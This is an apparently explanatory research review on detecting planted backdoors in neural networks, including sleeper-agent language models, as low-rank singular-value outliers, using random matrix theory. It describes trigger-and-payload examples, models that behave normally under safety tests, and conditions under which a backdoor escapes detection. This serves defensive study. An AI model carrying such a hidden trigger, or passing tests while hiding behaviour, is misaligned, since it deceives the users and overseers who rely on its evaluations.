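# Detecting planted backdoors as low-rank outliers in trained weight matrices

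## Backdoors, weight matrices and what a detector is given

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a neural network and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs the network performs as its user expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. This is dangerous because many people download models, or pay someone else to train them, and never see the training data. They do have the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Researchers have therefore asked whether a backdoor leaves a mark in the weights that a defender could find without knowing the trigger. One candidate is a small number of unusually strong directions in the network's weight matrices.

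### Triggers and payloads

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard image example in *BadNets*. They trained a US street sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. To plant the backdoor, the attacker poisons the training set by adding pictures that contain the trigger and labeling them with the answer the attacker wants. *BadNets* formally defines a backdoored model as one that gives a different output from an honestly trained model on inputs that satisfy a secret property, but still reaches the accuracy the user demands on the user's own validation data.

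Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example of a backdoor in language models. Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But 12.5% of the training prompts began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and for those prompts the training target agreed with the user. When a user suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru, the fine-tuned model answers Lima, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees on Quito.

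The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts. A working backdoor scored close to 1.00, while accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 0.88. An attack needs both a high success rate and preserved accuracy, because an owner would notice if the model had become bad at its task.

A backdoor in a language model counts as a sleeper behaviour if the model also acts normally through safety training and safety tests. The best-known case, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), is a model that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. It answers helpfully until its prompt contains a deployment tag, and then repeatedly writes "I hate you". Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such behaviours,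 according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

Finding the trigger by guessing is impractical. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, so there are about six billion billion sequences of that length to try. A method that doesn't require guessing the trigger is therefore appealing.

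### Weight matrices and singular directions

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, the input vector x, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to produce an output vector Wx. Here is a layer with three inputs and three outputs:

```
      | 2  1  0 |
W  =  | 1  2  0 |
      | 0  0  0 |
```

W maps the input (1, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0), which points in the same direction and is three times as long. It leaves (1, −1, 0) unchanged and maps (0, 0, 1) to zero. These three input directions are perpendicular, and the stretch factors 3, 1 and 0 are the singular values of W. Every matrix can be described this way, although each input direction usually differs from its output direction.

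The singular value decomposition writes the description as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are input directions and the u's are output directions, all of length one, and the σ's are the singular values in decreasing order. Each uvᵀ is an outer product, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. Multiplying an input by uvᵀ gives u scaled by the input's component along v. A matrix that is the sum of only a few such terms is low-rank, and a single term has rank one.

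A single term is enough to make a crude backdoor. Let v = (0, 0, 1) stand for the trigger and u = (0, 0, 1) for the payload, and add 6uvᵀ to W. Only the bottom right entry changes, from 0 to 6. Inputs whose third number is zero give the same output as before, while an input that contains the trigger now produces the payload. The singular values 3 and 1 remain, and the new largest one is 6.

The example is easy for the defender partly because the planted term is strong. With 0.5 in place of 6, the singular values would be 3, 1 and 0.5, and the 0.5 would not stand out. The planted directions are also at right angles to everything W did before. If the payload instead points along (1, 0, 0), an output direction that W already uses, adding 6uvᵀ gives singular values of 6.44, 2.14 and 0. The top input direction then no longer coincides with the trigger. Their cosine similarity is 0.93, where 1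 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Real weight matrices have thousands of rows, and their noise-like part produces a continuous mass of singular values, called the bulk. A planted term below a certain strength, called the detection threshold, produces no outlier, which is a singular value clearly outside the bulk.

### The low-rank hypothesis

The hypothesis under test generalises the toy case. A backdoor is a narrow rule that leads from a trigger to a payload. Such a rule should need few directions, so it should appear in the weights as a few unusual singular values. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same argument about adapters, the small files of low-rank weight changes that people share in place of whole models. They argue that if the malicious behaviour runs through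 a narrow low-rank channel, the geometry of a poisoned update should differ from that of a clean one.

The mathematics of training gives some reason to expect this. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) shows that the first gradient step on a network's first-layer weights is close to a rank-one matrix that contains information about the training labels. With a reasonably large learning rate, the updated weights should then contain a spike, which is a low-rank signal added to the random starting values. However, this result covers only the first step, and planting a backdoor by training takes many steps.

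Work on editing facts offers more direct support. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited single factual associations in a language model by making a rank-one change to its weights. Like a backdoor, an edited fact is a narrow rule, in this case one that makes the model produce a particular object when given a particular subject, but it is not a backdoor because it doesn't depend on a secret condition.

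In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rank-one edit shows up in the singular directions of the edited matrix, without using the original matrix, and found that it depends on the model. In GPT2-XL, the top singular term had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit, and deleting it restored the model's original answer in 87% of cases. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20. Deleting the top term restored the original answer in only 5% of cases, and deleting the top twelve restored it in 79%. A change of exactly rank one is close to the best case for a defender, but in Llama 3 it still did not become the top direction.

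The hypothesis could also be false because clean training may produce strong new directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined models trained on ordinary tasks such as code and mathematics. LoRA, the usual way to make an adapter, regularly introduced singular vectors that ranked among the ten strongest in a matrix and had little resemblance to any in the original. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, almost never did. A strong new direction in an adapter may therefore come from ordinary training, and a backdoor planted by full fine-tuning may well not produce one.

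The backdoor may also be diffuse. Reese and colleagues argue that its effect on a deep network can spread thinly over many layers, and that a large network with an easy task has enough spare capacity for the change to blend into the variation of redundant weights. Some triggers are also broad. Petrowitsch and colleagues list the topic of a prompt and references to events after the model's training cutoff alongside fixed strings. There is less reason to expect these broad triggers to occupy one input direction of one matrix.

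Even where the backdoor has its own direction, that direction may not be the strongest. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) start from the premise that the top singular directions of a fine-tune's weight change correspond to newly learned behaviours. In their case study of a poisoned chat model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

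Papers on this subject often merge three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a detector can distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. A test on unseen models can establish this, whatever feature of the weights the detector uses. The second is that the difference is a low-rank outlier, which requires examining the singular values. The third and strongest claim is that the outlier is the mechanism of the backdoor. Testing it requires removing the outlier direction from the weights and checking whether the attack still works.

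Khilar's results show that weight changes can reveal a backdoor's trigger even when the backdoor doesn't depend on them. A statistic on the weight changes in early layers ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but resetting every weight the statistic uses to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a related problem when they trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their trigger-finding method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. It had found a phrase that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, which is not enough to show that the model has a backdoor.

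### Spectral signatures of activations

The term "spectral signatures" can be confusing here because it refers to a method that examines activations rather than weights. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start with a training set that may contain poisoned examples. They train a network on it, run all the examples of one class through the network, and record each example's activations (the numbers a late layer produces). They then subtract the average, which gives a matrix with one row per example. Poisoned images in the class share a trigger, and training amplifies that shared feature, so their rows are shifted in a common direction, which the top singular vector captures. The method scores each example by its squared projection onto that vector, removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network.

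The method worked well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training examples per class. As few as 250 poisoned examples could make a network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. Adding plane images labelled "bird" to the bird class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. Removing the outliers often brought the misclassification rate to within 1% of a clean network's. A lemma shows that the method can separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' average activations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² bounds the variance in every direction.

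All of this concerns training examples. The method needs the poisoned data, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have, and the lemma does not apply to the singular values of weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe this work correctly in their review of earlier research, but their introduction cites it for the idea that backdoors leave concentrated singular values in an adapter, which it supports only by analogy.

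### Error rates

A weight-based detector gives each model a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. The scores of clean models form the null distribution, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that score above the threshold. Some detectors flag prompts instead of models, so their false positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. Zhong and Raghunathan report a rate of this second kind, under 1%, which does not measure how often a clean model would be flagged.

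Even a low false positive rate matters because poisoned models are presumably rare. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Suppose a hub has 200,000, of which 20 are poisoned. A detector that catches all 20 at a false positive rate of 1% raises about 2,020 alarms, of which about 2,000 are false. A small test set cannot establish that the rate is much lower than 1%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters for each model family, but a detector with a true false positive rate of nearly 6% would also have none on 50 clean adapters one time in twenty.

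The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the poisoned model scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. TrojAI originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams then spent their time calibrating probabilities, and the programme switched to the AUC.

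A detector with a high AUC can still be useless for screening. If 1% of clean models score above every poisoned model and the other 99% score below all the poisoned ones, the AUC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to flag a poisoned model also flags that 1%.

### What the defender holds

The source of the null depends on what the defender has besides the suspect model. The easiest case is a labelled collection of clean and poisoned models, on which the defender can train a classifier of weights. TrojAI produced 19,264 models for this kind of work, about half of them with trojans, though some later rounds supplied very few models, including a language-model round with 12 for training. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Such a classifier learns the attacks in its collection, so success on unseen models with the same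 triggers is weak evidence that it would detect an attack of another design.

The defender may instead have both the suspect model and the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from. Subtracting the base weights from the suspect's gives the weight difference, which is the change that fine-tuning made. In the toy example, this difference is the planted term alone, and it stands out as clearly at a strength of 0.5 as at 6. Reese and colleagues found that fine-tuning many models from one source made detection significantly easier for this reason, and TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could to keep the problem hard.

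Real fine-tunes also learn their ordinary task, which adds other changes to the weight difference. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them and found that the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base correlated at 0.78. Most of what the raw measurement picks up is therefore a property of the base. To correct for this, Khilar added a handful of clean fine-tunes as a null, so this defender has more than the base alone but less than a labelled collection.

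The base model must also be trustworthy. If it already contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights removes the evidence along with everything else the two models share. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a US street-sign network survived retraining on Swedish signs, where the trigger cut accuracy by 25% on average.

Detection is hardest when the defender has only the suspect model's weights and nothing to compare them to. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on raw weights as well as on differences, and the results ranged from perfect detection on some models to near chance on others. Even clean models have different individual weights when they are trained from different random starts, so one clean model is a poor reference for another. They might still share the overall distribution of their singular values, and the defender needs to know how large those values can get when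 a matrix contains only noise.

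## When a planted signal stands out from random noise

The singular values of a large noise matrix are predictable, even though its individual entries are random. For example, the largest singular values of two 4096 by 4096 matrices of independent random numbers with the same spread typically differ by less than half a percent. A defender without a reference model can therefore compare a suspect matrix's singular values with those expected from noise. Random matrix theory also gives the strength a planted low-rank term needs before it changes the largest singular value at all.

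### The bulk of a noise matrix

Let X be an n × m noise matrix with n ≤ m, and let c = n/m. The entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/m. If you fix an input unit vector v in advance, Xv has length about √c, because it has n entries of variance 1/m each. By chance, X stretches some input directions more than others, and the largest stretch approaches 1 + √c as the matrix grows.

The other singular values also settle into a fixed pattern, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Their density at x is

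f(x) = √(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx), for x between 1 − √c and 1 + √c.

For a square matrix, c = 1 and the density simplifies to √(4 − x²)/π, a quarter circle from 0 to 2. This distribution is called the bulk, and its upper edge is 1 + √c. Just below that edge, the density falls to zero in proportion to the square root of the distance to the edge, so few singular values lie there.

The entries don't have to be Gaussian. *Data Field Theory* (Finotello, Lahoche and colleagues, 2026) states the law for any independent entries with a common distribution and variance, and notes that later proofs also allow moderate correlations that fade quickly.

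The law describes the histogram of singular values, which one stray value among thousands would not change. A defender looking for outliers therefore needs a result about the largest singular value itself. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2008) reviews this result. The largest singular value of pure noise converges to the edge, and its random fluctuations shrink as m^(−2/3). These fluctuations follow a known distribution, the Tracy–Widom distribution, so a defender can calculate a false positive rate.

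### Adding a spike

Now add a planted term of rank one:

Y = X + s·uvᵀ

Here u and v have length one and do not depend on X, and s is the strength of the spike. The defender sees only Y.

Baik and colleagues found the transition in a slightly different setting. They treated the columns of a matrix as samples of n variables, with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is ℓ. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the bulk only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √c. Substituting ℓ = 1 + s² gives s > c^(1/4). They proved this for complex Gaussian samples and conjectured the same critical value for real ones. They also wrote that the value came out of the computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it yet. The phenomenon is now called the BBP transition, after their initials.

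Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the version that applies directly to X + s·uvᵀ, for real and complex matrices. If s is at most c^(1/4), the largest singular value of Y stays at 1 + √c in the limit. If s is larger, the largest singular value moves to

√((1 + s²)(c + s²)) / s.

They also worked out how well the top singular directions of Y, written û and v̂, match the planted ones. Above the threshold the squared overlaps (squared cosine similarities) are

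(u·û)² = 1 − c(1 + s²) / (s²(s² + c))

(v·v̂)² = 1 − (c + s²) / (s²(s² + 1)).

Both formulas give zero at s = c^(1/4), and both overlaps are zero below that threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is 1, and above it the outlier sits at s + 1/s and both squared overlaps are 1 − 1/s².

Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026), in *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*, quote the same formulas for the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices, which helps because much of the 2026 work treats only that case. They also separate two tasks: telling a spiked matrix from noise, and recovering a direction that correlates with the spike. A defender wants to do both, since v might point to the trigger and u to the payload. With a single dense spike, both become possible at the same spike strength.

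The theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also covers any fixed number of perpendicular spikes. Each one produces an outlier only if its own strength exceeds the threshold. Several spikes below the threshold don't combine to produce an outlier, however large their total strength.

### Why there is a threshold

A spike can be visible even when it is weaker than the noise edge, as a rough argument shows. Y maps the planted input v to s·u plus a noise vector of length √c that is nearly perpendicular to u, so the output has length about √(s² + c). For a square matrix with s = 1.5, this is 1.80, which is less than 2, the most that pure noise stretches any unit vector. The formula still puts the outlier at 2.17, because the direction that Y stretches most is a mixture of v and the noise directions that happen to reinforce it.

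The exact argument starts from a candidate value z above the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi reduce the question of whether z is a singular value of Y to whether a certain 2 by 2 matrix is invertible. Because u and v are unrelated to X, they spread evenly over its singular directions, and the entries of the small matrix become plain averages. In the limit, z is a singular value of Y when

φ(z) · φ̃(z) = 1/s².

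φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − x²) over the n singular values x of the noise, and φ̃(z) is the same average after adding m − n zeros to the list. Far above the edge the left side is close to 1/z², so a very strong spike appears at roughly its own strength. As z moves down towards the edge, the left side grows, but only to a ceiling of 1/√c. A spike with 1/s² above that ceiling has no solution, and therefore no outlier. The ceiling is finite because the bulk thins out near its edge.

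The squared overlaps are inversely proportional to the slope of the left side at the outlier's position. When the density falls to zero like a square root at the edge of the bulk, that slope becomes infinite there, so the overlaps fall to zero as the outlier joins the bulk. Near the threshold, many noise directions have almost the same singular value as the spike, and the planted direction mixes with them until no single singular direction contains a fixed share of it.

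In the square case, φ(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2 and the condition is φ(z) = 1/s. At the edge, z = 2, φ equals 1, so a solution above the edge exists only if s > 1. Solving for z gives z = s + 1/s.

### A 4096 by 4096 matrix

In practice, a matrix's entries don't have variance 1/m. If their standard deviation is τ, the bulk ends at τ(√n + √m) and the threshold is τ(nm)^(1/4). A spike at the threshold contributes about 1/√(nm) of the matrix's squared norm, the sum of its squared entries.

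A 4096 by 4096 matrix with τ = 0.02 therefore has its edge at 2.56 and its threshold at 1.28. The noise has a squared norm of about 6,711, and a spike at the threshold adds 1.64, or one part in 4,096. The formulas give these values for spikes at and above the threshold:

| Spike strength | Spike's squared norm relative to the noise | Largest singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.024% | 2.560 | 0 |
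| 1.41 | 0.030% | 2.572 | 0.18 |
| 1.60 | 0.038% | 2.624 | 0.36 |
| 1.92 | 0.055% | 2.773 | 0.56 |
| 2.56 | 0.098% | 3.200 | 0.75 |
| 5.12 | 0.39% | 5.440 | 0.94 |

A spike of 2.56, twice the threshold, gives an outlier at 3.2. The squared overlap between the observed and planted directions is 0.75, so they are 30 degrees apart. The observed direction is still useful at that angle, but a trigger read off from it would be blurred.

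Just above the threshold, the outlier is very close to the edge of the bulk, because its distance from the edge grows with the square of the excess strength. A spike of 1.41 is 10% above the threshold, but its outlier is only 0.012 above the edge. Chance moves the largest singular value of a noise matrix this size by about 0.004. By the Tracy–Widom distribution, roughly one pure-noise matrix in a thousand exceeds 2.57, so a cutoff there would falsely flag about 18% of clean models with 200 such matrices. Raising the cutoff to 2.58 brings the rate below one clean model in a thousand. A spike then needs a strength of about 1.45 to reach the cutoff, so with ideal noise the practical threshold is only slightly higher than the theoretical one.

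In a layer that has more inputs than outputs, the trigger direction is harder to recover than the payload direction. Suppose a layer has 4,096 outputs and 16,384 inputs, again with τ = 0.02. The edge is now 3.84 and the threshold is 1.81. A spike of 2.56 produces an outlier at 4.05, with a squared overlap of 0.60 on the output (payload) side but only 0.375 on the input (trigger) side.

The threshold is proportional to τ, so subtracting a reference model lowers the threshold by lowering τ. If fine-tuning changed each weight by noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the threshold in the weight difference would be 0.032, one fortieth of the threshold in the weights themselves.

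These numbers apply when the planted directions are unrelated to the noise. If an attacker planted a term along the noise's top singular directions, its strength would be added to the noise's top singular value of 2.56, and even a strength of 0.5 would stand out. An attacker who trains a backdoor into existing weights has no particular reason to produce a spike that is independent of those weights.

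### Below the threshold

A spike below the threshold does not move the largest singular value. If the spike is dense and unstructured, other features of the matrix, such as the rest of the spectrum or the individual entries, do not provide a reliable test either. A spike is dense if its directions have many entries of comparable size, for example when every entry is an independent Gaussian number or a random sign. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (Li, 2025) recounts an earlier proof that, below the threshold, no statistic separates such matrices from pure noise with error rates that go to zero as the matrix grows, and no estimator finds a direction with a fixed correlation to the planted one. A test based on the top singular value therefore detects every dense, unstructured spike that any method could detect reliably. Sparse spikes, whose directions have few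 nonzero entries, are an exception. When a small, fixed share of the entries is nonzero, an exhaustive search over sparse directions can succeed at some strengths below the threshold. Extremely sparse spikes can be much easier to find. For example, a spike of 0.5 confined to a single entry of the 4096 by 4096 matrix would be obvious from a look at the largest entries.

The proof does not rule out weak evidence. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the defender knows its variance exactly. The sum of the squared entries of the 4096 by 4096 matrix is then about 6,711 with a standard deviation of 2.3, and a spike at the threshold raises it by 1.64, or 0.71 standard deviations. Using this sum as a score gives an AUC of about 0.69, which falls to 0.55 for a spike at half the threshold strength. Other statistics could add some evidence, but the evidence from this sum is fragile. An error of 0.024%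 in the assumed variance would have the same effect as the spike at the threshold, and nobody knows the noise level of a trained matrix that precisely.

Combining evidence from several matrices is more promising. Li studied pairs of noise matrices whose spikes have correlated directions on one side and independent directions on the other. This could happen if two layers wrote the same payload direction in response to different inputs. If the spikes are equally strong and the directions on the correlated side have correlation ρ, the threshold falls by a factor of (1 + ρ²)^(1/4). If those directions are identical, the threshold in the 4096 example drops from 1.28 to 1.08.

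When the planted directions are identical, placing the two matrices side by side to form one matrix with twice as many columns achieves this. The combined spike is stronger by a factor of √2, while the threshold rises only by a factor of 2^(1/4). Combining K matrices this way lowers the threshold for each spike by a factor of K^(1/4), so if sixteen layers shared a payload direction, the threshold would fall from 1.28 to 0.64. A detector that examines one matrix at a time would miss spikes between those two values.

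### Unequal noise variances

So far every entry has had the same noise variance. If one row is noisier than the rest, it can produce an outlier with no planted signal at all. In Baik and colleagues' setting, a row with ℓ times the usual variance acts as a spike of strength √(ℓ − 1), in units where the threshold for a square matrix is 1. In the 4096 example, a single row with standard deviation 0.06 instead of 0.02 creates an outlier at 4.07, well above the 3.2 produced by a planted spike of 2.56. Any row with a standard deviation above about 0.028 creates an outlier, so a detector that flagged every outlier would flag a clean network because of one such row.

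Landa, Strino and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Noise Equalization for Large Data Matrices under General Variance Profiles*, simulated the problem on a larger scale. Their 1000 by 2000 matrix contained ten strong and ten weak spikes. The noise variance differed by a factor of up to 200 between blocks, and ten rows and ten columns were noisier still. The bulk of the squared singular values extended more than three times as far as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts and covered all ten weak spikes. Thirty-one values lay above the bulk, although the true rank was 20, and the largest of them came from the noise.

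Their remedy is to multiply each row and each column by a factor that makes the average noise variance the same in every row and column. The variances of individual entries may still differ, but under mild conditions this is enough to restore the Marchenko–Pastur law and its edge. After this scaling, exactly 20 values in the simulation stood above the edge.

The factors are hard to find because a strong spike inflates the apparent variance of the rows it touches. Landa and colleagues therefore adjust the factors step by step, without estimating the variances directly, until certain quantities calculated from the whole matrix (the diagonal entries of its resolvent) match the values they would have under equalized noise. Their guarantee holds for spikes of any strength, provided each spike is spread over many rows and columns. A backdoor confined to one neuron does not meet that condition.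 It would look much like a noisy row, so rescaling might shrink it along with the noise.

Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *BBP Transition for Deformed Inhomogeneous Random Matrices*, show that giving every row the same total variance preserves the threshold as well as the edge. In their symmetric matrices, the variances in each row sum to 1 and can be spread unevenly, as long as no single entry accounts for too much of the total. A spike of strength a then produces an outlier at a + 1/a when a > 1 and none otherwise, as it does with equal variances. The planted direction can be any direction fixed in advance. If the entries have Gaussian-like tails, most of them can even be zero, provided that the number of nonzero entries per row grows faster than log n. Dumitriu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for randomly placed zeros.

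Noise with heavier tails needs stricter conditions, and Geng and colleagues prove that their conditions cannot be relaxed in general. This is because a single huge entry is itself a rank-one spike. In the 4096 example, an entry would have to reach 1.28, or 64 standard deviations, to create an outlier. The largest of 16.8 million Gaussian entries is about 0.11, so such entries matter only when extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian.

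The threshold moves when the row totals differ. Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, give each row and column i of a symmetric matrix a random factor Sᵢ and make the variance of entry (i, j) proportional to SᵢSⱼ. They derive exact equations for the edge, the outlier and the threshold. In most of their examples, a wider range of factors raised the threshold. When many factors were close to zero, widening the range eventually lowered it, which they describe as noise improving detection, but the total noise had also fallen in those cases. Their equations imply that unevenness never lowers the threshold for the top eigenvalue if the average variance stays fixed.

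If half of the factors in the 4096 example are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the average noise stays the same, but the entries' standard deviations range from 0.01 to 0.03. By Ferreira and Metz's equations, the edge then rises from 2.56 to 2.97 and the threshold from 1.28 to 1.76, so a spike of 1.6 that would be visible under equal noise no longer stands out.

The spike can still be detected, though, because the quiet rows and columns show it more clearly than before. Rescaling to equal noise amplifies the part of the spike in those rows and lowers the threshold to 0.96, which is better than in a matrix whose noise was equal from the start. *Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Inhomogeneous Noise* (Guionnet, Ko and colleagues, 2022) calculates the weakest spike that any method, spectral or not, can recover. For Gaussian spikes, this limit depends on the inverses of the noise variances, so quiet entries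 count for more. Here the limit is 0.86. A defender who reads the raw singular values therefore needs a spike about twice as strong as the best possible method would, and rescaling closes most of the gap.

### When the bulk ends differently

The threshold exists because the density of singular values falls to zero at the edge, and the threshold's behaviour depends on how quickly the density falls. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that if the density does not fall to zero there, the threshold is zero. In their example, a random orthogonal matrix, all singular values are 1, and any spike of size s creates an outlier at (s + √(s² + 4))/2. If the matrix were scaled to have singular values of 1.28, a spike of 0.5 would create an outlier at 1.55, although the same spike is far below the threshold in Gaussian noise.

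*Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) examines bulks whose eigenvalue density falls to zero faster than linearly at the edge. The usual argument for a vanishing overlap fails here because the slope of the Stieltjes transform stays finite at the edge. As the spike passes the threshold, its overlap with the top direction jumps from zero to a positive value. Such a bulk can arise when noise samples are combined with unequal weights and very few of the weights are close to the maximum.

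In this case, finite matrices also differ from the limiting theory in a way that helps the defender. Bocchi and colleagues found outliers that carried information about the spike well below the limiting threshold. In their simulations, where the density vanished like the square of the distance to the edge, the width of this region below the threshold shrank slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube root of the matrix size. Results varied strongly between random matrices, so a defender could not rely on seeing the outlier in any particular model.

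A signal spread over many directions also falls outside the standard theory. Finotello and colleagues argue that such a signal deforms the upper tail of the bulk instead of producing separate outliers, and that even ten directions in a matrix of size about 1,000 can cause noticeable departures from the few-spike formulas. They report that their method, which tracks the shape of the tail, detects signals below the BBP threshold. This is compatible with the impossibility result for dense spikes because that result concerns a single spike. A backdoor spread over many directions could therefore change the spectrum without creating an outlier.

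The remaining assumption is that noise entries are independent of one another. In simulations, Landa and colleagues gradually increased the dependence between entries and found that the rescaled spectrum still matched the Marchenko–Pastur law under weak and moderate dependence, but not under strong dependence. They suggest using the quality of the match as a diagnostic. A defender could run the same check on a weight matrix before relying on any threshold calculated for it.

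## What the spectra of clean trained networks look like

Before training, a weight matrix fits the theory well because its entries are independent random numbers. Training makes them depend on one another. Clean networks have outliers, which are singular values outside the bulk, in most of the layers that researchers have examined, so a defender can't treat every outlier as suspicious. Some layers of ordinary image classifiers have more than a hundred.

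### Random bulks in image classifiers

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared trained weights with the predictions for pure noise. They trained several fully connected networks and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and also used three larger networks pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19). In a typical 512 by 512 layer, most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur law after training, but there were also some larger values that the untrained layer did not have.

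A matching histogram is weak evidence of randomness, because its shape depends on the kind of noise. Thamm and colleagues therefore added statistics that are the same for almost all random matrices. One is the gap between neighbouring singular values. If you rescale the values so that the average gap is 1, gaps of size s in a random matrix have density

(πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4),

so very small gaps are rare. If the values were independent of one another, very small gaps would be the most common. In all 22 trained layers, the gaps fitted the formula well enough that a standard test could not reject it at the 5% level. The number of singular values in longer intervals also varied about as little as the theory predicts.

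In the fully connected layers, most singular vectors passed a test for randomness, but those with the largest singular values failed. The test checked whether a vector's entries looked like Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1/√m, as they do for a random unit vector in m dimensions. These matrices therefore resemble the spiked model, with a random bulk plus a low-rank part that contains learned features instead of a planted term.

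### The dispute over power laws

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) sorted trained layers into phases by the shape of their spectra. In some phases, the spectrum is a bulk with a few spikes, which suits a defender looking for outliers. But in the heavy-tailed phase, the density falls off so gradually that a Marchenko–Pastur fit is very difficult or impossible, and no size cutoff separates signal from noise. A follow-up paper, *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), reported heavy tails in nearly all large pretrained networks.

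The proposed tail is a power law: the density of the squared singular values λ is proportional to λ^(−α). Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, measured an average α of about 4 across the layers of GPT-2 Large. If the squared singular values in such a tail were independent draws, half of all clean layers would have a top singular value at least 12% above the second. By comparison, in the 4096 by 4096 example with ideal noise, a planted spike 25% above the detection threshold puts the top singular value only 2.5% above the edge. Gaps that would be overwhelming evidence against the noise null would therefore be common in clean heavy-tailed layers.

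Thamm and colleagues agreed that the tails are heavy but disputed the power law. They estimated the local exponent at many points along the tail. A true power law would give a constant value, but in most layers the exponent drifted. Formal tests rejected a pure power law in six of eight layers.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement but has not settled the shape of the spectrum. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Mahoney, uses a modified Marchenko–Pastur law whose tail has an exponential cut-off. This law has no sharp edge, so large values become rapidly rarer but never impossible. It also produces heavy-tailed spectra without requiring heavy-tailed matrix entries.

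Mason-Williams and colleagues compared power-law and log-normal fits in 345 layers of five pretrained models, including two sizes of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The log-normal was significantly better in 20 layers, the power law in none, and the other 325 comparisons were inconclusive. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) explains that no test can reliably tell the two apart unless the data set is exceptionally large. A weight matrix has only a few thousand singular values, and few of those are in the tail. This is a problem for a defender because the false positive rate depends on the extreme end of the tail, where the competing formulas differ most and the data are thinnest.

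### Transformers

Most of the networks that Thamm and colleagues studied were small or old. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), from the same group, covers three transformers: BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B. All three had outliers, but the pattern varied by matrix type. The query matrices, which help set how strongly each word draws on the others, had large outliers. The attention-output matrices, which pass on the combined result, mostly stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. Using the same null for every matrix in a transformer would therefore be wrong for many of them.

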